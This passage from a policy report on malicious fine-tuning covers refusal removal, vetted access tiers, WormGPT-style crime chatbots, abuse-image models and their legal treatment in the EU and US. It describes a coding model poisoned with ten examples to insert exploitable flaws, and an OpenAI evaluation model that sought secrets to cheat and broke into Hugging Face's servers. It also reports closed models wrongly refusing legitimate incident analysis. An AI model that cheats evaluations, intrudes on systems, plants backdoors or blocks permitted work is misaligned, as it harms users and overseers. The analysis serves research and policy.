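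Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model released on 1 September 2026, gives a more recent example. Specialists in chemistry and biology tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, generally using an earlier helpful-only snapshot. They rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

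Anthropic found that the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (those involving knowledge that serves both good and bad ends). It also gave over-optimistic plans and guessed at figures, faults that Anthropic thinks may be worse than in the released version. A helpful-only model is therefore an imperfect guide to how the released model would behave without its refusals. Fafuła's abliterated models similarly differed from their originals in ways beyond refusing less.

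Training a model further to make it helpful-only is malicious fine-tuning of the anti-refusal kind, as OpenAI uses the term. It is acceptable mostly because the weights stay inside the company. Anthropic gives outside evaluators access to versions of its models without harmlessness training, but it keeps control of those models. Someone who stole the helpful-only weights would have a capable model with hardly any refusals left to remove, even if the company had approved its creation for safety research.

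### Looser safeguards for vetted customers

Anthropic also gives some customers fewer restrictions without changing the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A Life Sciences Verification Program handles access for biology, and Anthropic plans a similar programme for cybersecurity. At launch, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic had made the same arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, working with the US government and starting with a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

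Other businesses can benefit from Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. The product uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes for a person to review, but customers can't give the model whatever prompts they like.

Mythos 5.1 still has refusals in its weights, and the helpful-only version is a separate model. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The card at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", which is misleading, because elsewhere Anthropic calls its safeguards "more permissive".

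OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for people who defend computer systems, uses both methods. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), customers in the Daybreak Blue tier get GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Customers in Daybreak Red get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and get better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

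Wallace and colleagues call these same two kinds of training malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI used them to imitate an attacker, and a year later used them to make a product that it keeps on its own servers and lets approved customers use.

OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of method matters. It measured how often each version completed advanced requests, for example to bypass a login system or to combine several flaws into one attack:

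| Version | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests. But OpenAI designed the test to show the effect of retraining, so the results provide little information about everyday defensive work, which OpenAI says the filters also block.

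The gain in skill was less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, ExploitGym. But Sol did best on a harder benchmark, ExploitBench, under the standard step limit, and scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber may therefore differ from Sol mainly in refusing less often.

OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. An uncensored model on Hugging Face has none of these controls.

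OpenAI still decides who qualifies. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. When OpenAI restricted the full cybersecurity capabilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers, it said the group included the US government but declined to name the other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a financial interest in approving customers, and outsiders can't check its choices. That is a reason to want independent oversight of the vetting, though it doesn't make GPT-5.6-Cyber comparable to a model anyone can download.

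The versions differ in where the change lies and who can get at the result:

| Version | What changed | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 1776 | The weights | Anyone |
| Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot | The weights | Anthropic and its testers |
| Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards around the same weights as Fable 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations |
| Daybreak Blue | Filters around GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved defenders |
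| Daybreak Red | The weights | Approved defenders |

A definition based on fine-tuning would cover Daybreak Red but not Mythos 5.1, although both give selected customers help that other people can't get.

### Hugging Face's investigation

People who defend uncensored models often argue that refusals obstruct legitimate security work, and Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 looks like a strong example. After an autonomous AI system broke into its servers, the company wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code to a language model. Closed models misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

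Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. It identifies the model as the one in Z.AI's repository and mentions no modification. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, wrote that Hugging Face investigated with "their own open-source models". That phrase could suggest a custom version, but Hugging Face's more specific account does not support that reading.

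The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can block urgent and legitimate work. As far as the public record shows, a standard open-weight model did that work, so the case isn't evidence that anyone needed to remove a model's refusals. Hugging Face writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems. A vetted account with OpenAI or Anthropic might have solved the problem of refusals, but the data would have had to leave those systems. The account would also have had to be in place before the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before they need it.

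### Whose approval counts

Authorisation is a fairly good test of whether removing refusals is acceptable for closed models, because the developer can withdraw access. But approval doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. The intrusion at Hugging Face came out of an evaluation that OpenAI was running itself, in which a model looked for secret information that would help it cheat. Models are also unreliable at determining whether someone is authorised. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, which is one reason to check customers' identities before giving them access to the model.

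When a model's weights are public, it isn't clear whose approval would count. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to modify, so in a general sense it permitted Perplexity to make R1 1776, but it also permitted a fraudster to modify R1 for help with letters to pensioners. The original developer's permission therefore can't distinguish the two. Approval by whoever modifies the model can't either, since a criminal can approve his own project just as Perplexity's management did.

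Approval for one purpose also doesn't cover what other people do with the published files. Perplexity's page on Hugging Face has shown more than 57,000 downloads in a month, along with 11 further fine-tuned versions and 12 compressed ones. The people who made those versions didn't need to share Perplexity's purpose or ask its permission.

Governments disagree about what a model should refuse, so deferring to them does not settle which fine-tuning is malicious. A government that treats criticism of its leaders as a threat to public order could call R1 1776 harmful in the same terms that others use for a model that explains how to make explosives. It could say that a foreign company took a model with working safeguards, trained them away, and released the result to the public. That description would be accurate if "safeguards" means whatever the developer trained the model to refuse. Academic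 definitions that let the defender decide what counts as harm allow the same argument. Sokhansanj's test of uncensored models already included requests that break Chinese rules.

The two complaints are not equally good, because instructions for explosives can help someone kill people, whereas an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre mainly tells people what happened. But a definition can reflect that difference only if it names the harms it covers, such as mass-casualty weapons, fraud or child sexual abuse material. If it refers only to "safety features" or "refusals", then training DeepSeek's model to discuss Tiananmen Square also counts as malicious.

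## Models modified for crime, abuse or sabotage

Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot built for fraud, an image model adapted to depict child sexual abuse, or a model trained to harm whoever runs it, but such models can be hard to classify as malicious fine-tuning. Some of the best-known crime chatbots run on weights that their sellers probably never changed, and a sabotaged model may refuse dangerous requests just as the original did.

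### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT, a chatbot that would help with crime, appeared in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground forum. One of its creators shut it down that August, according to Cato Networks (2025), a network security company. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* reports that it ran on GPT-J, an open model. GPT-J is a base model without refusal training, so WormGPT's makers had no refusals to remove. They may have trained it further on criminal material, but nobody independent seems to have examined the weights to confirm this.

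Other people have since reused the name. Cato found two variants advertised on BreachForums, another underground forum. One ran on xAI's model Grok, and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato, got access to the variants, and both wrote phishing emails and scripts for stealing Windows passwords when he asked.

Both variants relied on a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that a service adds to every conversation. Simonovich told The Record that the sellers used these prompts to define how the models behaved, and that he had not found a vulnerability in Grok or Mixtral. The Grok variant seems to have used xAI's ordinary developer interface. If so, the weights stayed on xAI's servers.

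A system prompt doesn't reveal whether someone has also retrained the model. This matters more for the Mixtral variant, because anyone can download Mixtral and change it. In a statement reproduced by CISO2CISO, Simonovich describes the makers as manipulating system prompts "and potentially employing fine-tuning on illicit data". Casper and colleagues go further, writing that research has identified open-weight variants "fine-tuned specifically to perform malicious tasks", and cite 2025 work by Simonovich. If they mean his report on WormGPT, it doesn't establish that the variants were fine-tuned.

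The two Dolphin-based hacking tools on GitHub were also existing models in a new wrapper, and 10a Labs describes the other cybersecurity tools and malware generators in its survey the same way. Somebody had changed the weights of these models earlier, for other reasons.

| Tool | Model underneath | What is known about the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | No refusals to remove, further training unconfirmed |
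| Grok variant | Grok | Probably unchanged |
| Mixtral variant | Mixtral | Fine-tuning possible but not shown |
| Two hacking tools on GitHub | Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral | Dolphin's maker had removed the refusals, and the tools' maker changed nothing more |

So a person can set up a crime chatbot without fine-tuning a model, and customers need even less skill. The Grok variant ran as a Telegram bot, and 10a Labs found 110 applications on GitHub that connect uncensored models to Telegram.

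A definition that requires fine-tuning would exclude the Grok variant. For the GitHub tools, it would cover Eric Hartford, who made Dolphin for the reasons given in his essay, but not the person who advertised a malware generator.

The model a service uses still affects what can be done about it. xAI could close the seller's account, but Mistral has no control over a downloaded copy of Mixtral. Neither company answered The Record's requests for comment.

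### Sexual abuse images

Changes to the weights play a larger part in the abuse of image models. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight diffusion models, a common type of image generator, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove such material, and a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues. This kind of modification is closer to capability training than to refusal removal, because it changes what the model can depict.

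The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 (Henrys, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*). Of these, 3,440 were videos, up from 13 in 2024 (National Crime Agency, *New guidance for parents and carers*), and about 4,600 were still images. In the first six months of 2026, the IWF flagged 6,310 images (Digital Trends, 2026, *AI-generated child abuse images are surging*), nearly three times the average monthly rate for still images in 2025. Part of the rise could come from more searching or more reports from the public.

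The harm extends to real children. The National Crime Agency describes a gang that took pupils' photographs from a British school's website, used AI to turn them into more than 100 sexual images, and tried to blackmail the school. Report Remove, a service that helps young people get intimate images of themselves taken off the internet, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed somebody had doctored their photographs, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

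These figures measure the abuse, but not how much of it depends on modified models. An offender might use a commercial service or an unmodified model, and the finished image seldom shows which was used. The claim that modified open-weight models are the usual tool therefore rests on the research that Casper and colleagues cite.

### Laws about the tool

British law covered AI-generated abuse images before there was any legislation about AI. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that since 1994 the offences have included "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, however they were made. Lawyers may still disagree about which offence applies to an image that is highly realistic but recognisably artificial. But these laws concern images, and someone who adapts a model and shares it may never make or keep one.

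Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A file of weights seems to count as information in electronic form, and an online service built around an unmodified model could count too. The section doesn't mention fine-tuning, weights or refusals, so it makes no difference whether the modifier trained the model, edited it directly or only added instructions.

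Whether the offence covers a model depends on what somebody made or adapted it for. On that wording, a general-purpose image model is not illegal merely because a user could generate an illegal image with it. The definition covers only images, so a model that only writes stories describing child sexual abuse appears to fall outside it.

People who possess or supply a tool have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This could protect someone who converts thousands of models without looking closely at them. The defence doesn't cover making or adapting a tool, where the purpose is part of the offence. A hosting site doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out.

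The intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people investigating crime also have defences. Separately, the government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced powers for ministers to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers, who would check whether a model can produce this material. The law would then treat the same output differently depending on who asked for it and why.

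Section 72 was not yet in force on 28 July 2026, when the official text still marked it as "prospective", with no start date. The Act became law on 29 April, and only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. Digital Trends describes adapting a model for this purpose as already illegal, which on this evidence was premature.

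Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did take effect on 29 June. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for making "purported intimate images", roughly fake intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Merely possessing such a tool is not an offence under this section.

Section 99 also defines a tool's purpose by whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for this use. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove what the maker privately intended, and a maker can't avoid liability by labelling the tool as art software if everything else about it suggests this use.

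The offence is defined without reference to consent, but people have a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop the tool being used on anyone who hadn't agreed. A developer who adapts an image model so that adults can make pictures of themselves would have to rely on that defence. Somebody who publishes the weights might find the defence hard to use, because users can switch off any filter that comes with a downloaded model.

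The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a European Union ban covering AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026.

### Models that harm the person who runs them

In all of these cases, the user gets what they wanted and someone else is harmed. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, demonstrated the reverse, where the user is the one harmed. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she poisoned an open-weight model by training it on examples designed to make it misbehave.

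She began with a harmless test, in which fine-tuning made a model switch between JavaScript coding conventions even after it was explicitly told not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model do this reliably, and the whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

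One researcher did this as a demonstration, and the account doesn't include a success rate or the number of models she tried. The demonstration is evidence that this kind of sabotage takes few resources, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt it.

The attack can work without removing the model's refusals. The poisoned model might insert a security flaw when a programmer asks for an ordinary login page, but it could refuse requests for help with a bomb as firmly as before. A researcher who measured harmfulness by sending the model prohibited requests, as Qi and colleagues did, might find no change.

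The poisoned model also falls outside OpenAI's two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Paxton-Fear's training was not meant to stop the model refusing, and it was not capability training in the usual sense because it made the model worse at its job. Chen and colleagues define malicious fine-tuning as training that deliberately steers a model towards harmfulness. Their definition fits much better because it doesn't specify who has to be harmed.

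The models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, so a user would have some sign that something was wrong. A saboteur would want to avoid such side effects, because a user is much less likely to notice a problem if the model misbehaves only in its code.

Having the weights doesn't help the user much. Digital Trends points out that engineers can take ordinary software apart to map what it does, but have no comparably reliable method for a model. A programmer can still check the code a model writes with the reviews and scanning tools they would use on a colleague's. These checks would catch familiar kinds of flaws, but wouldn't show whether the model had been poisoned or was just bad at writing secure code.

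Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several people, any of whom could insert a hidden behaviour, and that this makes it harder to work out who was responsible. In the market for compressed copies, for example, a large repackager's semi-automated conversion process could spread a poisoned model under a name that users already trust.

### Evidence of purpose

Calling any of these projects malicious requires some evidence of what the maker intended, and a name is weak evidence. Simonovich told TechRepublic that WormGPT is now "a recognizable brand" for uncensored models, so a seller can put the name on almost anything. A product's description can also make a malicious product look harmless. The Grok variant's description presented it as an "Uncensored Assistant" and otherwise put its purpose in positive terms, according to CyberScoop.

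Where a seller advertises a chatbot is more informative than its name. Someone who offers one on BreachForums has chosen an audience with a known interest in crime. Similarly, 10a Labs says that an application's public description on GitHub usually reveals more about its use than the page of the model it runs on.

Prices and buyers can add to this evidence. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) reports that the original WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year. A person who pays that much on a crime forum probably has a use in mind. But a price list doesn't prove that anyone paid, and not every customer is a criminal, since Simonovich obtained access to study the product.

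For image models, the training data can be nearly conclusive evidence of malicious intent. A person who trained a model on photographs of child abuse would struggle to offer an innocent explanation, and possessing the photographs is already a crime. But people can publish a modified model's weights without the training data, so investigators may need to seize a computer to find the data.

A saboteur leaves the least evidence, because the attack only works if the model looks ordinary. The saboteur would not advertise it on a crime forum, and would give it a name and description like those of any other coding model. Even the training data might not prove malicious intent, since ten bad examples among thousands are easy to overlook and could have been included by mistake. A saboteur could also have slipped them into a public dataset that a start-up then used to train its coding model, in which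 case the start-up would have fine-tuned and published the dangerous model without any bad intent.

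## How laws and official guidance treat modified models

A start-up that accidentally publishes a sabotaged model has no bad purpose, so an offence defined by purpose, like the British ones on tools for making abuse images, would probably not apply to it. The general AI laws of the European Union and the American states mostly ignore the modifier's purpose and assign duties according to the amount of computing used. Computing use is easier to check than purpose, but it is a poor measure of refusal removal, which requires very little computing.

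### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Whether the Act covers a model depends largely on its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations. If training used more than $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced models and so has "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

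The EU AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when they become the new model's provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply with the Act.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a difference is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

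The European Commission reasons that this much training will probably change the model enough for regulators and business customers to need documentation, and will probably involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission also thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk. This implies that the original provider is mostly responsible for smaller changes.

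The guidelines treat fine-tuning as only one way to modify a model, so abliteration seems to count as a modification too. But abliteration uses almost none of the training compute that the criterion measures.

### One third of the original compute

Suppose a developer used $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a model on 50 trillion tokens. A modifier would reach the threshold at a third of that compute, or $10^{25}$ operations. Compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters. The modifier would therefore have to train on roughly a third as much data as the developer, or about 17 trillion tokens.

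The table compares some invented modifications of this model, assuming one pass through the data and 500 tokens per example.

| Modification | New training data | Compute | How far below the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abliteration | None | Almost none | Not meaningful |
| Refusal removal with 100 examples | 50,000 tokens | $3 \times 10^{16}$ | About 330 million times |
| Refusal removal with 100,000 examples | 50 million tokens | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | About 330,000 times |
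| Capability training in biology | 500 billion tokens | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | About 33 times |

The third row uses a millionth of the original compute. That is more than enough to remove refusals, which Qi and colleagues did with only 100 harmful examples.

Training that adds capabilities also falls below the one-third threshold. The hypothetical biology project uses more than a thousand times as much text as the 300 million tokens of training that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. A biology start-up could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below that threshold.

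The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". There is a good case for a high threshold, because many people fine-tune models for harmless reasons and few of them could carry out a systemic risk assessment. A relative threshold is also fair to people who modify small models, since training a smaller model on the same dataset takes less compute. But the amount of training is a better guide to whether a model has gained knowledge than to whether it has become more likely to comply with harmful requests. That second change matters most to a casual misuser, and it takes so little training that it barely counts towards the threshold.

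### Whether the threshold is decisive

Because the threshold is only "indicative", regulators have some room to treat a modifier as a provider below it. They could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this argument harder, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

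The guidelines also give a reason not to count refusal removal. A provider cannot get its model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and the provider still has to manage it. If refusals don't lower a model's classification, it is hard to see why removing them should raise it. This fits OpenAI's finding that a determined adversary can eliminate nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. The drawback is that an uncensored copy gets the same classification as its original, even though an ordinary user would get very different answers from the two.

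The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, case by case.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ (about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$) for any other model. For example, if a developer used $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train a model without systemic risk, a modifier who knows this can use up to $3 \times 10^{24}$ without becoming a provider. A modifier who can't estimate the figure would become one at a ninetieth of that amount. Refusal removal at $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations would still be about a thousand times below the lowest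 of these thresholds.

The 2025 consultation draft set a lower threshold for modifiers of general-purpose models, around $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran, another law firm. The final version raised the threshold about a hundredfold for a model that took $10^{24}$ operations to train.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has since published more answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the answers explain how duties may change with how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system. Control also matters in the original guidelines. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a company's paid service, the company still holds the weights, which may be an important reason to treat the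 company as the modifier.

### What the modifier would owe

A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model takes on few safety duties. They must document their changes, but not the rest of the model. They must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Modifiers outside the EU have to appoint a representative there as well.

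Modifiers who release the weights under a free and open-source licence, without charging for the model, need only the copyright policy and the data summary from this list. So even if the maker of an uncensored model used a third of the original compute, which is unlikely, they could meet their duties as a provider without restoring any refusals.

If the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified model does too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. The modifier must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risks. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

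The definition of placing a model on the market may exclude some modifiers, because it requires supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", although the supply can be free. The guidelines list uploading a model to a public site as an example, and a company that publishes an uncensored model to attract customers would probably meet the definition. A hobbyist's position is less certain. A fraudster who modifies a copy for his own use supplies the model to nobody, so the rules for providers are poorly suited to his case. Fraud law is more useful there, since it applies regardless of how he produced his fraudulent letters.

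The rules are stricter for companies that modify their own models. Any later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider's duties continue throughout. On this reading, OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer security requests would be part of Sol's lifecycle, however little compute it used. An unrelated party who gave an open-weight model the same kind of training would normally have no duties under these rules.

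Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. CADE reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

### What original developers have to assume

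Small modifications rarely make the modifier a provider, so the original developer's duties regarding them matter a great deal. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another adequate way to comply with the Act.

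Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. They also have to test whether the safeguards withstand that pressure, to the extent that their case for release depends on those safeguards. The code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk.

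Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, an open-weight developer cannot honestly claim that refusals alone are robust. The developer would have to show that the model is not dangerous even when it complies with harmful requests, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering data and delaying the publication of the weights. Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

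The code also requires evaluators to be as skilled at bringing out a model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant risk scenario, and it suggests fine-tuning as one method. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and the resources to find refusals that artificially lower a score. This is meant to catch results like the ordinary gpt-oss model's score of 0.0 on one biology test.

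Samwald and colleagues don't specify how much money or expertise the person doing the fine-tuning has. They are more precise about people trying to steal unpublished weights. One standard type of attacker is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. OpenAI assumed a fine-tuner with a budget of perhaps seven figures, but another developer could assume a much weaker adversary, as Meta did for Code World Model.

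For open weights, the timing of the assessment matters more than anything the developer does later, because a signatory can restrict, withdraw or recall a closed model if its risks become unacceptable, but not published weights. The code requires developers to include a safety margin to allow for safeguards being deactivated later and capabilities improving after the assessment. Developers also have to monitor the model after release. One suggested method is to watch software repositories and public forums for patterns of use, much as 10a Labs did in its survey of uncensored models.

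The code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories also have to consider other possible systemic risks, including those from child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images. A modified model that helps someone write a few fraudulent letters would cause real harm, but far too little to count as a systemic risk.

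The biology start-up is harder to classify. It isn't a "misuse actor", so a signatory that matched only the skills of likely misusers might never test what such a company could achieve with private laboratory data. Evaluators must also consider how people are expected to use the model, but this part of the code concerns the tools around the model and the systems people build with it. The start-up could use well under a third of the original compute. Only the safety margin clearly applies to it, and the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. METR found the same gap in OpenAI's test.

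### SB 1047 and its successors in the states

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modification more directly than the AI Act does. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative". That category also included unmodified copies, copies changed in other ways, and copies combined with other software.

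Removing a model's refusals, whether by abliteration or further training, would therefore have produced a derivative. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. This made responsibility clear, but it worried supporters of open-weight models because a developer could face legal trouble over what a stranger did to its weights. Under the "reasonable care" standard, a developer would not automatically have been liable for every derivative, but it would have had to plan for foreseeable modifications.

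One of Newsom's objections to the bill was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The objection applies to most compute thresholds and is particularly relevant to fine-tuning, which can make a small model dangerous in one area without making it large.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but dropped the detailed scheme for derivatives. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. But a person counts as a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. If someone uses $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations to remove refusals from another company's model, the compute that went into the original doesn't count toward their total.

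SB 53 is mostly about transparency. Developers of frontier models have to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and large developers have to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. A large developer also has to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. Outsiders can hold the company to that explanation when it retrains its own model, but the requirement has little effect on people who download the model and retrain it.

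The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million in compute costs. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a more capable one, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. It had no equivalent rule for ordinary fine-tuning.

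The same version went further than SB 53 on harm caused by other people. A developer would be responsible for harm another person caused only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Thousands of uncensored models are already online, so a developer could hardly argue that refusal removal was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that no alternative design, short of keeping the weights private, would have prevented the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring much of it into line with California's law.

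The table compares what each approach does about a modifier who uses far less compute than the original developer.

| Rule | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Who answers for a small change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | Normally above a third of the original compute | Mainly the original provider, if the model has systemic risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and more than $10 million | The original developer, within the limits of reasonable care |
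| SB 53 | If the modifier's own compute exceeds $10^{26}$ operations | No specific rule for strangers' changes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | No specific rule for fine-tuning | The original developer, if it could foresee and prevent the harm |

None of these four rules depends on whether the modifier meant harm. Neither the novelist nor the fraudster from the opening example would become a developer or provider under them by removing a model's refusals.

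### The federal position

Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI models, and several current proposals would limit what states can do. On 4 June 2026, CNA reported that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a draft that would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development". Under the draft, states could no longer require companies to test models before release, but could still regulate how people use AI.

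That distinction is awkward for modified models, because fine-tuning counts as development even when its purpose is a fraudulent use. A state could presumably still punish someone who defrauds pensioners with an uncensored model, but a state law requiring people to test a model after retraining it might be invalid, even if it was meant to prevent the same fraud. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

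In the same week, President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests. Agencies would have up to 30 days to test a model before its release to organisations outside government. For an open-weight model, this could be the last chance to act on the results. But to learn what an attacker could do with the model, the testers would have to retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

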